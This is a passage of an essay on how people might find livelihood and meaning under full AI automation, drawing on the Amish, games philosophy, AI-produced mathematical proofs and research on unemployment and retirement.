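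The Pennsylvania farmer, 86-year-old Mervin Raudabaugh, turned down the $15.7 million. He sold the development rights to a farmland trust for just under $2 million, so nobody can ever build on the land. This protects farmers because the land's price then depends on what other farmers would pay. But it took an owner willing to give up more than $13 million, and Raudabaugh said that other families couldn't pass up such an offer.

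Tools can become unaffordable in a similar way. The blog post *wages under superintelligence* argues that if AIs get more out of every machine than people do, they would price people out of using machines at all. If an AI can grow 100 tonnes of potatoes with a rented tractor and a person can grow 50, competition between AIs could push the rent above the value of the person's whole crop. People would then earn only what they could with their bare hands.

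A reader replied that the Amish already live much better than that, and that people could set up similar enclaves. A household can indeed keep a horse or dig with a spade instead of renting the best tractor. But a household that replaces fuel with a horse needs more land to grow hay. It also needs skills that few office workers have, and the first bad harvest may come before they learn them.

### The Amish

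The Amish are the best evidence that people can turn down technology and thrive. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Their numbers double about every 20 years. In 1932 a geography student, Lyle Fletcher, doubted that the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, could survive the arrival of cars and good roads. The settlement had 13 church districts in 1920 and has nearly 270 now, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community*.

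Nearly all the growth comes from Amish families, which have five or more children on average. At least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults, but few outsiders do. The figures therefore show that a community can pass this life on to children who grow up in it, but they are little evidence of whether someone who loses an office job in middle age could take it up.

The Amish accept some technology. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, based on three years of research in Amish communities, finds that they care less about how a device works than about what it would do to their life together. In one settlement, about 100 building crews left each day for jobs elsewhere and needed a phone. Ministers feared that mobile phones would bring private texting, affairs and pornography. The crews instead got a landline phone attached to a black box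 that connects it to the mobile network and runs off a car's cigarette lighter. The whole crew shares the phone, which can't send texts and is too bulky to carry around.

The Amish sometimes bend the rules, and Ems often met members who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. She also warns against seeing Amish life as a utopia. Children get little formal education, medicine is limited, the communities enforce strict gender roles, and shunning can devastate those the church expels.

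In 1965, 71 per cent of men in the Holmes County Amish settlement were farmers or farm labourers. By 2025 only 11.4 per cent of household heads who listed an occupation worked in agriculture, and a third worked in carpentry or construction. Around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 41 per cent of Amish men still farm, compared with 5.5 per cent in the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. Amish America's *Indiana Amish occupations* describes a northern Indiana settlement where many work in factories. Elsewhere, families usually shrink when people leave farming, but Donnermeyer, in *Lancaster County Amish*, finds that Amish families there have stayed large.

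The price of land is one reason to leave farming. The Amish started 43 new settlements in the past year, and fertile farmland at a reasonable price comes first in the Young Center's list of reasons for starting such settlements. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that high land prices drive families out of Lancaster County to other states. Wherever they go, they need cash to pay income, property and sales taxes, as Amish America's *Do Amish pay taxes?* explains.

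The Amish thrive beside a rich economy that buys their carpentry. Under full automation, robots that could build houses would limit what an Amish builder could charge, just as the AI limited the barber's price. Some customers would pay extra for an Amish-built house, and tourists might still come. If that income wasn't enough, the settlements could go back to farming, but they would need far more land than they farm now, and their population keeps doubling. They would have to pay whatever price the owners of machines had set for that land.

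They also need a legal right to live differently. The Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?* describes one such right. Members of a recognised sect that objects on principle to insurance may stay out of the public pension system if they waive all its benefits. But according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Legislative Recommendation #59* (2024), Amish people who work for employers outside their sect must still pay the tax, for benefits they will never claim. A group of former office workers with no shared religion wouldn't qualify for the exemption at all. If they did leave on the same terms, they would give up the kind of benefits that Barnett and colleagues expect to support people with little or no capital.

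AI may be harder for the Amish to control than the telephone. One young man in Holmes County, whose church bans smartphones, uses his flip phone to call a number that connects him to ChatGPT. A local estimate in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* implies that fewer than 2,000 of the settlement's roughly 40,000 people have tried generative AI. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), an essayist doubts that any community could keep judging inventions one by one, because companies would release several more before it had finished discussing the first. The community might have to accept or refuse whole categories instead.

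Refusing machines makes neighbours need one another in a way that a hobby can't. If they won't use a robot to build a barn, they need each other's help to build it. Ems describes the Amish as wanting to keep their dependence on each other tangible. Each family's need is real because no family can change the rule against machines alone, but it lasts only as long as the community keeps the rule and enough young people choose to stay.

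### Gardens and home cooking

Most people who produce things at home today don't try to live on them. RFD News' *Study* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of up to 15,385 American adults by the research company Curion. It found that 69.2 per cent routinely make, grow or preserve food at home, but only 7.3 per cent call self-sufficiency a core part of how they live. Cooking from scratch was the most common activity, so the 69.2 per cent probably includes many people who cook with ingredients they bought.

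People also typically spend part of their income on their gardens. According to Garden Research's *National Gardening Survey* (2026), American households spent a record $79 billion on gardening in 2025, or $740 each, even though about 4.5 million households gave it up that year. Those figures include lawns and flowers, so they don't measure the cost of growing food.

Some people also garden to save money. Garden Research (2026) found that about two in three households planning to garden more in 2026 gave inflation as an important reason. If machines made food very cheap, this reason would disappear. If land became so scarce that food prices rose, a garden would be more useful, but only to people who already had one, and few back gardens could feed a family.

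### Making things that nobody buys

Like a garden, craft that isn't sold depends on outside income. The retired potter buys clay with a pension. Someone who makes chairs and sells none needs timber, tools, a dry room and a lot of free time.

Making things for oneself offers rewards that many paid jobs don't. A person who makes a whole chair chooses the wood, cuts the joints, decides when it is finished and finds out whether it holds, while a worker in a chair factory may fit the same part all day. The chair maker also becomes more skilled and has something to give away. Thompson and colleagues suggest that once people have met their basic needs, they may look to work for creative expression and constant learning. If so, full automation would take something from them unless AI could provide other tasks that were just as satisfying. Making things at home is an obvious candidate, and people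 don't need AI to provide it.

People still make chairs, although factories already make better and cheaper ones than most amateurs can. But amateurs can often make something the shops don't sell, such as a shelf for a crooked alcove. Under full automation, a robot could measure the alcove and build a better shelf within the hour, so the amateur's skill would no longer be useful. Neighbours who used to ask for help with a sticking door would ask the robot. Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that they would be missed if they stopped, and that AGI cuts that connection. He is writing about the whole economy, but amateurs could lose that sense on a smaller scale.

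After full automation, making gifts would keep more of its purpose than making things for oneself. A daughter may want a chair because her father made it, and a better-made one from a machine wouldn't replace it. She would lose something if he stopped, so in this narrow sense somebody needs his work, though a family only needs so many chairs.

It would also be harder for makers to keep control of the whole process. When a joint doesn't fit, the chair maker could reasonably ask a robot to cut it again, or to correct the plan or smooth the seat. After enough of these requests, the person is only choosing the wood. Someone working alone has to refuse this help every time, whereas an Amish community can refuse it in advance for everyone. People who refuse help for the sake of the difficulty are doing something like playing a game, which may or may not be as meaningful as work somebody needs.

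### What a living would require

Anyone with a patch of ground or a few tools can keep busy growing food or making things, and many would find it meaningful. Making a living this way is much harder. A household needs land that richer bidders can't take, enough skill to farm it, and neighbours to trade with for what it can't make. It also needs a government that allows this way of life and doesn't tax the household so heavily that it loses its land. If it still has to buy medicine or tools, it needs something to sell that machines haven't made almost worthless.

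Keeping the land out of the bidding costs somebody money. In the example, a household that kept paying $160 an acre for land that would otherwise rent for $1,600 would get a subsidy of about $7,200 a year on its five acres. The government could instead rent the land to the developers and give the household that money. If machines had made food cheap, the cash would buy far more food than the field could grow.

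People who wanted to leave the machine economy would therefore need much the same political support as people who wanted a basic income. The best practical reason to prefer land to a basic income is that a later government could cut off a payment overnight but would find it harder to take away a farm that a family owned and knew how to work.

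## Whether work nobody needs can be meaningful

A chair maker who cuts every joint by hand, with an idle robot beside the bench, is choosing to work in a way that helps nobody. Some people think such work can't be meaningful. Their reasoning, the argument from uselessness, comes to this:

1. Work is meaningful only if things would have turned out worse without it.
2. Under full automation, a machine could do whatever a person does at least as well.
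3. So under full automation no human work is meaningful.

Al-Gharbi's view that people want to be useful is close to the first premise, as is Restrepo's point about being missed. The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of full automation, so anyone who expects full automation should accept it. Musk accepts it but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks people could still have a job for personal satisfaction.

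The first premise is too strong even today. If a surgeon falls ill, a colleague can take out the patient's appendix just as well, and hardly anyone concludes that the first surgeon's work is meaningless. But the colleague has to give up an afternoon, so the first surgeon saves somebody effort by coming to work. A surgeon who works beside an equally good robot saves only machine time, like the barber whose hour of haircuts frees six minutes of an AI's time. That makes a difference, but probably not one that would make anybody feel missed.

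### Games

The first premise fails if games can be meaningful, because players take trouble over things nobody needs. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, and golf has all of them. Golfers have a goal, getting a ball into a hole, that makes sense without golf. They use only the means the rules allow. The rules forbid easier means, such as carrying the ball to the hole. Golfers accept these rules because without them there would be no game. New Statesman (2019) adds the example of a mountain climber, who would refuse a helicopter ride.

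Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, notes that scholars who cite the book often stop at its short definition of a game and miss its argument about the good life. The hero is the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food. To defend himself, he imagines a Utopia in which machines supply every need and have answered every scientific question. John Striver still wants to build houses there, although he could have one for the asking. William Seeker still wants to discover truths, although the computers hold all the answers, so he works them out himself, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution. Both men are playing games, because they turn down an easier way to get the same result. The Grasshopper concludes that an ideal life would consist of playing games.

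John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about technology, defends a similar ideal in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks people should welcome the end of paid work, because jobs are often insecure and take over workers' lives. He worries more that machines will cut the link between human effort and good results everywhere else, including science. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but he prefers a life of games and of worlds that people design for themselves. Games would still let people master skills and achieve difficult things, and friendships made while playing would be real.

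Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), discusses the philosopher Christopher Yorke's objection that nobody can make sense of Utopia as an ideal because nobody has a clear idea of what its games would be like. Danaher points out that "utopian game" is ambiguous. Once nobody needs to do anything, almost any activity counts as a game by Suits's definition. People already know what it is like to garden or make chairs when they don't need to, so that kind of Utopia is easy to understand. Yorke's objection is stronger against the games that Suits's Grasshopper hopes for, which nobody has invented yet and which would demand as much energy as people now spend earning a living.

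### Whether a life of games is serious enough

Someone who holds the first premise can answer that golf is enjoyable without being meaningful, and that a life of nothing but games would lack seriousness. Seriousness here has to do with what depends on the result and not just with caring about it, since chess players care intensely. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient may die, whatever anyone thinks of nursing. A lost chess game matters only as much as people have decided it should, and the players can take up something else tomorrow.

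The Grasshopper shares this worry. At the end of the book he has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses and that somebody needs to solve the old scientific problems again. Eventually they ban the computers. After a while everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games and believes humanity depends on them.

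The objection is right that something would be missing. But a nurse's work is serious because patients are in danger, so anyone who wants work to keep such high stakes is partly wishing for other people to stay in trouble. If a pill cured every cancer, cancer specialists would lose serious work. That loss would be real but worth accepting, and it would be monstrous to hide the pill to prevent it.

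Games also create obligations. A goalkeeper who doesn't turn up spoils the match for 21 other people. A robot could stop more shots, but it would be a poor substitute if the others wanted to play with their friend.

### When it matters who does the work

The goalkeeper is a counterexample to the second premise, because the other players want a particular person in goal. Some promises also require a particular person. If you promise to visit a friend in hospital, you can't send a robot instead, however good its conversation. But if you promise only that her lawn will be short when she comes home, a robot can mow it.

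Traditions can make people necessary regardless of how well they do something. Jewish mourners traditionally say a prayer called the Kaddish in a group of at least ten adults. If only nine have come, they need a tenth to say the prayer, and a machine that could recite it perfectly wouldn't count.

Raising a child involves both kinds of task. A girl probably doesn't care who washes her clothes, but she may care very much who comes to her school play, and no machine can be her father. Even if machines read her better bedtime stories than he does, she could still prefer his.

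These cases show that the second premise is false if "whatever a person does" includes keeping a promise or being somebody's father. But they wouldn't replace everything people would lose under full automation. Others need the tenth mourner, but the role takes no special skill. Golf can provide the skill, though nobody needs the result. Nursing has given people skilled work that others need, along with a salary, and it would be hard to find another activity that provides all three.

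### When even study and exercise need no effort

Full automation covers only economically useful tasks, so people would still have to do plenty for themselves, such as exercising to get fit. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. He contrasts it with deep redundancy, in which technology has advanced so much further that even the things people do in their free time no longer need effort. A drug could provide all the physical and mood benefits of exercise. A device could put a foreign language straight into the brain. Robots could look after children so well that parents who insisted on doing it themselves might wonder whether they were harming the child.

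Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing valued human roles. An accountant who loses their job can still become a good cyclist or a fluent Spanish speaker through practice. In Bostrom's deeper case, practice also loses its point unless the person values it for its own sake.

Bostrom thinks that several things could still make such a life good:

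- pleasure;
- rich experience, such as the appreciation of beauty;
- activity that people do for its own sake;
- artificial purposes, which are goals people adopt in order to have something to strive for;
- purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions.

Only the last two, artificial purposes and ties to other people, involve purposes in the strict sense, since a person can enjoy music without trying to achieve anything. Artificial purposes resemble Suits's games, as when somebody decides to climb a hill on foot and rules out every device that would make it easier. Ties to other people provide purposes that nobody invented for the sake of the effort. If a grieving friend asks for a letter in your own words, no machine can write it for you as long as the friend cares who wrote it.

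### Relationships, and work as a good in itself

Amodei sees less of a problem, arguing in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labour. He adds that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He likes swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, and it doesn't matter to him that others are much better at them.

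This is a good answer to anyone who thinks being worse than a machine makes an activity pointless. It is a weaker answer to people who want to be needed, because Amodei has not only hobbies but also a job in which thousands of people depend on his decisions. Friends also give each other practical help, such as carrying sofas and sitting up with sick children. If robots do all of that better, friends will still enjoy each other's company, but they will have fewer chances to show that they can be relied on. The Amish refuse some machines because they want their dependence on one another to stay tangible.

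Others think work is part of a good human life whatever it produces. Religious writers often start with Genesis, where God places people in Eden to tend the garden before the curse that makes work painful. Commonplace adds J.R.R. Tolkien's view that people make things because they are made in the image of a Maker, and the Catholic teaching that people become more fully human through work. The philosopher Jeffrey Hanson finds a secular version in Plato. On his reading, a carpenter understands what wood can bear and how to join it, so carpentry is a way of knowing part of the world.

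Hanson's carpenter knows wood and also meets a genuine need, and full automation would take away only the second of these goods. Religious believers have less trouble with the argument from uselessness, because they already think they work in the presence of a God who could do everything better. They tend the garden because God gave them the task. Someone without that belief would need another reason to think the task is theirs.

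The Federalist's *Big Tech's Plan To Make Work 'Optional' Is Evil* calls a future without labour a nightmare. It cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that in good work, others recognise our own contribution and we take responsibility for doing it well. But its most persuasive example is a three-year-old who is proud of a drawing because he made it. The drawing is as optional as any work Musk describes, since nobody needs it and the child didn't have to make it. It still means something to him, perhaps partly because a parent is delighted to see it.

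Not all Christians disagree with the Grasshopper, either. In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt offer an account of playing games that they think might fit the Christian idea of the life to come.

### Mathematics after the AI proofs

Mathematicians now face a version of William Seeker's situation. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

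Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to the race to solve such problems. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published their declaration on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems had been useful because anyone who solved one usually had a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that machines will produce true statements too quickly for anyone to do this. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that one of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared the situation to the difference between climbing Everest and being dropped on the summit from the air.

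The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November after working with Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* says that it consisted of 17 million lines of computer-checked code, with no version that people could read. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the point of mathematics is to ask why, and that the proof doesn't answer that at all. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that within about two weeks the code was down to 300,000 lines and leading mathematicians were starting to understand it.

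*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains how AI can separate solving problems from understanding them. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to build theories, train students and create things of lasting beauty. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so rewarding people for solving problems served them all. AI makes it possible to solve problems without advancing the other goals.

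Tao divides problem solving into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, checks it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. Tao thinks authors who can't give a clear, expert talk on their result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

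A rule that a result doesn't count until people understand it would keep mathematicians necessary, much as the rule about ten mourners keeps people necessary. But it would bind only those who accepted it. An engineer who needed a theorem to design a turbine could rely on the verified proof without waiting for anyone to explain it.

### Whether the goal was ever understanding

Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but disagrees that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the many whose temperament seems to be wrong according to the letter.

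How much mathematicians lose to AI depends on what they were hoping for. If an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, those who wanted to know whether it is true have their answer, and those who wanted to know why have a great deal to study. Those who hoped to prove it first have lost that chance for good, and can only work on it as Seeker would, knowing that a proof already exists.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further criticisms. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but says universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. He thinks it strange for universities to blame machines for becoming extremely good at producing what they rewarded. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He says mathematicians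 already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and he sees verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. He compares the old admiration for solving hard problems to the prestige of finding longitude at sea, and says nobody mourns that satellite navigation has made this easy.

Nguyen's comparison works for people who want the answer, such as a ship's captain, who needs to know where the ship is but doesn't need to work it out personally. It works less well for people who took up mathematics to see why something is true, since a machine can't understand it for them.

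Boston Review has a more suspicious explanation of why mathematicians talk about "understanding". Earning a living by playing doesn't sound very serious to people who don't think work should be a pleasure, so mathematicians look for a more respectable name for what they are after. If that is right, mathematicians were already being paid to play one of Suits's games, and the medallists are defending that game when they defend understanding. But a person can enjoy the game and also want the understanding it leads to.

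### The dispute over credit

Credit causes as much anger as the loss of understanding. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research and copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, The Straits Times reports. In their declaration, the medallists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without properly citing earlier work.

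The *Leiden Declaration*, which mathematicians published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. The reason it gives, which Tao quotes, is that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. András Juhász of Oxford takes a more relaxed view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants public mathematical knowledge and understanding to grow, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries. He would protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but he wouldn't keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

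Someone who cared only about understanding wouldn't mind much who proved a result first, so the quarrel suggests that mathematicians also want recognition. They have practical reasons to want it, since universities hire people for what they have proved. Credit would still have another use after full automation, because readers often need to know where an idea came from to understand it.

### Understanding for oneself

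When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never itself a cube. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, and then the differences between those differences:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

He found that the same thing happens with any power. Fourth powers end in a row of 24s, and in general nth powers end in a row of n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This didn't get him to Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians already knew the rule. But when a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better because he had spent happy hours discovering it himself.

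Gowers's boyhood work meets none of the conditions in the first premise. The world would have been no worse without it, and a textbook already gave a better account. It was worth doing because of what it did for him. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, makes the same point in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?*, where he says that a model passes a milestone when it first answers a question, while a student who first answers it has learned how to think.

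The value of understanding survives full automation, because a person's understanding is their own and they still have to think to get it. That value would be less secure in Bostrom's deeper case, where a device could give an 11-year-old everything Gowers learned from his hours of thinking. The understanding would be just as good, but the hours would need some other justification, such as the happiness they bring.

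AI could also tempt people to skip the thinking long before then. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries that mathematicians who rely on AI will lose the direct experience of understanding. The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI* describes a father who had been teaching his five-year-old son arithmetic for 20 minutes a day. After the news, he told the boy they might do maths tomorrow, knowing that they wouldn't. A reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because submarines exist. The reader has the better argument, since the father had taught arithmetic even though calculators had been faster at it than people for decades. But his reaction suggests that he had kept up the lessons partly because he hoped the boy might one day contribute something.

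Many mathematicians expect to keep contributing. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, thinks that people will supply new theories while AI fills in technical details, and that the joy of studying mathematics won't change. Jacob Tsimerman, another 2026 winner, expects AI to become better than people at everything professional mathematicians now do, and doubts that theory-building will be an exception (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Some early evidence supports Deng's view. After an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, people used its technique within a week to settle an unrelated problem. But this only shows that people can contribute while AI leaves useful work undone. If Tsimerman is right, mathematicians will have to find joy in studying mathematics without contributing to it.

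Enjoying mathematics doesn't pay a salary either. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Quanta Magazine that theorems bring no value to the world except to mathematicians, though some turn out to be useful much later. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that whatever the purpose of mathematics, people need ample opportunity to study and think to achieve it. Governments and universities have paid for much of that opportunity. According to Understanding AI, a White House report has already used AI in mathematics as a case study to argue for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions. A retired professor could go on studying the Riemann hypothesis on a pension, as the potter goes on making pots, but a student would need someone willing to pay for years of training that may benefit only the student.

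## How people fare when they do not have to work

Millions of people already live without paid work, some of them very contentedly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on five groups who don't have a job or may not need one: the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, people who live on a spouse's income, and citizens of the Gulf states, whose governments have long offered them comfortable jobs. The reviewers, who all work at Google DeepMind, conclude that how such people fare depends on three things: whether they chose their situation, whether they can get elsewhere what a job provides besides money, and what their society expects and pays for.

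Many people would expect a gloomier answer. In an American poll that the review cites, 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

To measure wellbeing, researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole and, separately, how they felt the day before. They also test memory, diagnose depression and count deaths. These measures don't always move together, so people can be content while their memory or health declines.

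### What a job provides besides money

The idea that a job provides more than income owes much to research in Marienthal, an Austrian village about 20 miles from Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. The factory closed as the Great Depression began. A team led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied the effects from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study* by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria. The team kept records on 478 families and collected time sheets from 80 people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

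*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes people who did less once they had more time. Villagers borrowed fewer library books, read newspapers less carefully and stopped going to their clubs, except those with a financial benefit, such as a cycling club that provided insurance. Near the end of the study, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so they timed people with a stopwatch from a hidden spot. They concluded that the women were unpaid but not really unemployed, because they still had households to run.

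Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later turned these observations into a theory. People take a job for the income, which she called its manifest benefit, but a job also has five unplanned, or latent, benefits. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them active. Jahoda thought unemployment made people miserable mainly because they lost these latent benefits. The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. He argued that lack of money caused most of the misery, because it stops people from planning their lives.

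The Marienthal study can't settle this dispute because the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time. Families with about 34 schillings a month per adult were often still classed as "unbroken", while those with 19 to 25 schillings had fallen into despair or apathy. That pattern fits Fryer's account at least as well as Jahoda's. The researchers also had political aims. Clavey (2019), a historian, places the study in the Marxist debates of the time about the future of the working class. But many Marxists expected unemployment to make workers rebel, so they would not have wished for a finding of apathy.

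Later research supports both theories in part. Chan and colleagues report that Creed and Macintyre compared the two among unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, structured time and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity didn't. The study looked at people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether these factors affected wellbeing or the reverse. For example, someone who is already depressed may find it harder to structure a day.

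### Work compared with the same amount of money

Ninety years after the first study, researchers went back to Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for about a year. Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme so that they could test it (*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, 2025). They sorted the 62 people in the first intake into similar pairs and randomly chose which person in each pair would start four months earlier.

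Participants who had started their jobs reported more of Jahoda's five benefits of work (structure, activity, social contact, shared purpose and recognition) than those still waiting. Their physical health was much the same. Comparisons with jobless people in other towns suggest that the gains largely lasted. Nobody who finished the preparatory training turned down the job. The results are good evidence that jobs help people who have been unemployed for a long time. But those with jobs also had more money, so the experiment can't show how much the work itself contributed.

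Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two. They worked with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs and only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly divided the camp blocks into three groups for eight weeks:

- People in the work group earned 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for roughly three days' work.
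- People in the cash group received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- People in the control group received 50 taka for answering the survey.

The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day.

The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, control over one's life and stability into one index. Compared with the control group, the index rose by 0.21 in the work group and by only 0.06 in the cash group, a rise small enough to be chance. Depression fell more in the work group than it had in a year-long counselling programme in the same camps. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the eight weeks, 66 per cent of them were willing to give up a cash payment to work another week unpaid.

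That result is hard to square with the standard economic model, in which work is only a cost. It also complicates Jahoda's theory. The researchers gave some workers a calendar of their working days to test whether structure helped, and it made no difference. They also found little sign that the social side of the job or its benefit to the community explained the gains. The most notable finding was that workers, especially men, felt more valuable to their families. Men who received only cash ranked themselves slightly lower in the family than men in the control group did, while women gained from both the work and the cash.

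The experiment lasted only two months, and the researchers warn against applying it to other places. The refugees were very poor and had little else to do. They had also heard that aid organisations needed the information to improve their services. The experiment did not test whether they would have valued the job as much if a camera on a pole could have done it, which is the question that matters most for full automation.

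### How little work is enough

If a job helps for reasons other than pay, a short one might help nearly as much as a long one. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues tested this using a British survey of about 85,000 people of working age, conducted between 2009 and 2018. They compared each person's answers at different times, so lasting differences between people in personality or education couldn't distort the result.

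The main measure was a questionnaire about distress, scored from 0 to 36, where higher scores mean better mental health. Unemployed men who took a job of eight hours a week or less scored 1.11 points higher, and unemployed women 0.93 points higher. Men in jobs of 9 to 24 hours gained between 0.9 and 1.5 points, with no steady rise as the hours increased. Among people with jobs, mental health hardly differed between those working one to eight hours a week and those working 44 to 48.

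Men who had been out of the labour market altogether, for instance because of long illness or caring for family, were an exception. Short hours raised their life satisfaction but brought no clear improvement in their mental health. Some people may also have found work because they were already feeling better, although the researchers adjusted for health problems that limit work.

Based on this finding, Kamerāde told the University of Cambridge that if there isn't enough full-time work for everybody who wants it, everyone should work a much shorter week. One 40-hour job would then become five eight-hour jobs. Keynes proposed three-hour shifts, or a 15-hour week, to satisfy the same urge to work. By this evidence, people need fewer hours than that. Sharing jobs would only be possible if some work remained, and eight hours at £15 an hour comes to £120 a week, so most people would also need another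 income.

### Losing a job and retiring from one

Unemployed and retired people both go without work, but on average they fare very differently. Chan and colleagues conclude that losing a job lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health more than the lost income would explain. Their evidence comes from surveys that follow people over time and from factory closures, which are useful because everybody loses their job at once, including healthy people. In Denmark, Browning and Heinesen found that workers who lost their jobs this way were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year than similar workers who didn't, and still 11 per cent more likely 20 years later. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so poverty alone probably doesn't explain these deaths.

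Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good over an average day as people with jobs, because they spend more of the day on things they enjoy. They are still much less satisfied with their lives.

More than 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. When Mo Wang followed people through retirement, well-being hardly changed for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for about 5 per cent. Wang found no group with a lasting decline, but could only include people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

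Chan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to choice. Unemployed people are by definition looking for work, while most retirees wanted to stop. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that illness, an employer or family duties forced them to retire, and these people fare more like the unemployed, even after researchers adjust for health and income. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of choice, since unhappy people may be more likely to say they were forced to retire.

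Expectations are another part of the explanation. A German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed unemployed people into retirement. Their income and daily routine barely changed, but they became significantly more satisfied with their lives. The simplest explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to have a job. The result is also evidence that idleness itself was not making them unhappy, because they were as idle as before.

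Retirement may do harm that satisfaction surveys miss. Retirees' sense of purpose falls slightly on average, though it often rises among those who leave exhausting jobs in which they had little say. Memory may suffer too. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules and concluded that early retirement causes a substantial drop in mental abilities. Chan and colleagues treat this link as established.

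Comparisons between countries are not secure evidence that retirement harms memory, because countries that let people retire early may differ in other ways that affect memory tests, such as how long that generation spent at school. Chan and colleagues cite later studies within the United States and Britain that avoid this problem and reached the same conclusion. But those studies don't show that the harm comes from losing paid work rather than mental effort, which people could get in other ways. If retirement does harm memory, many retirees are losing abilities while telling researchers that they are happy with their lives, which would make satisfaction a poor test of whether people are declining.

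### Lottery winners and a thousand dollars a month

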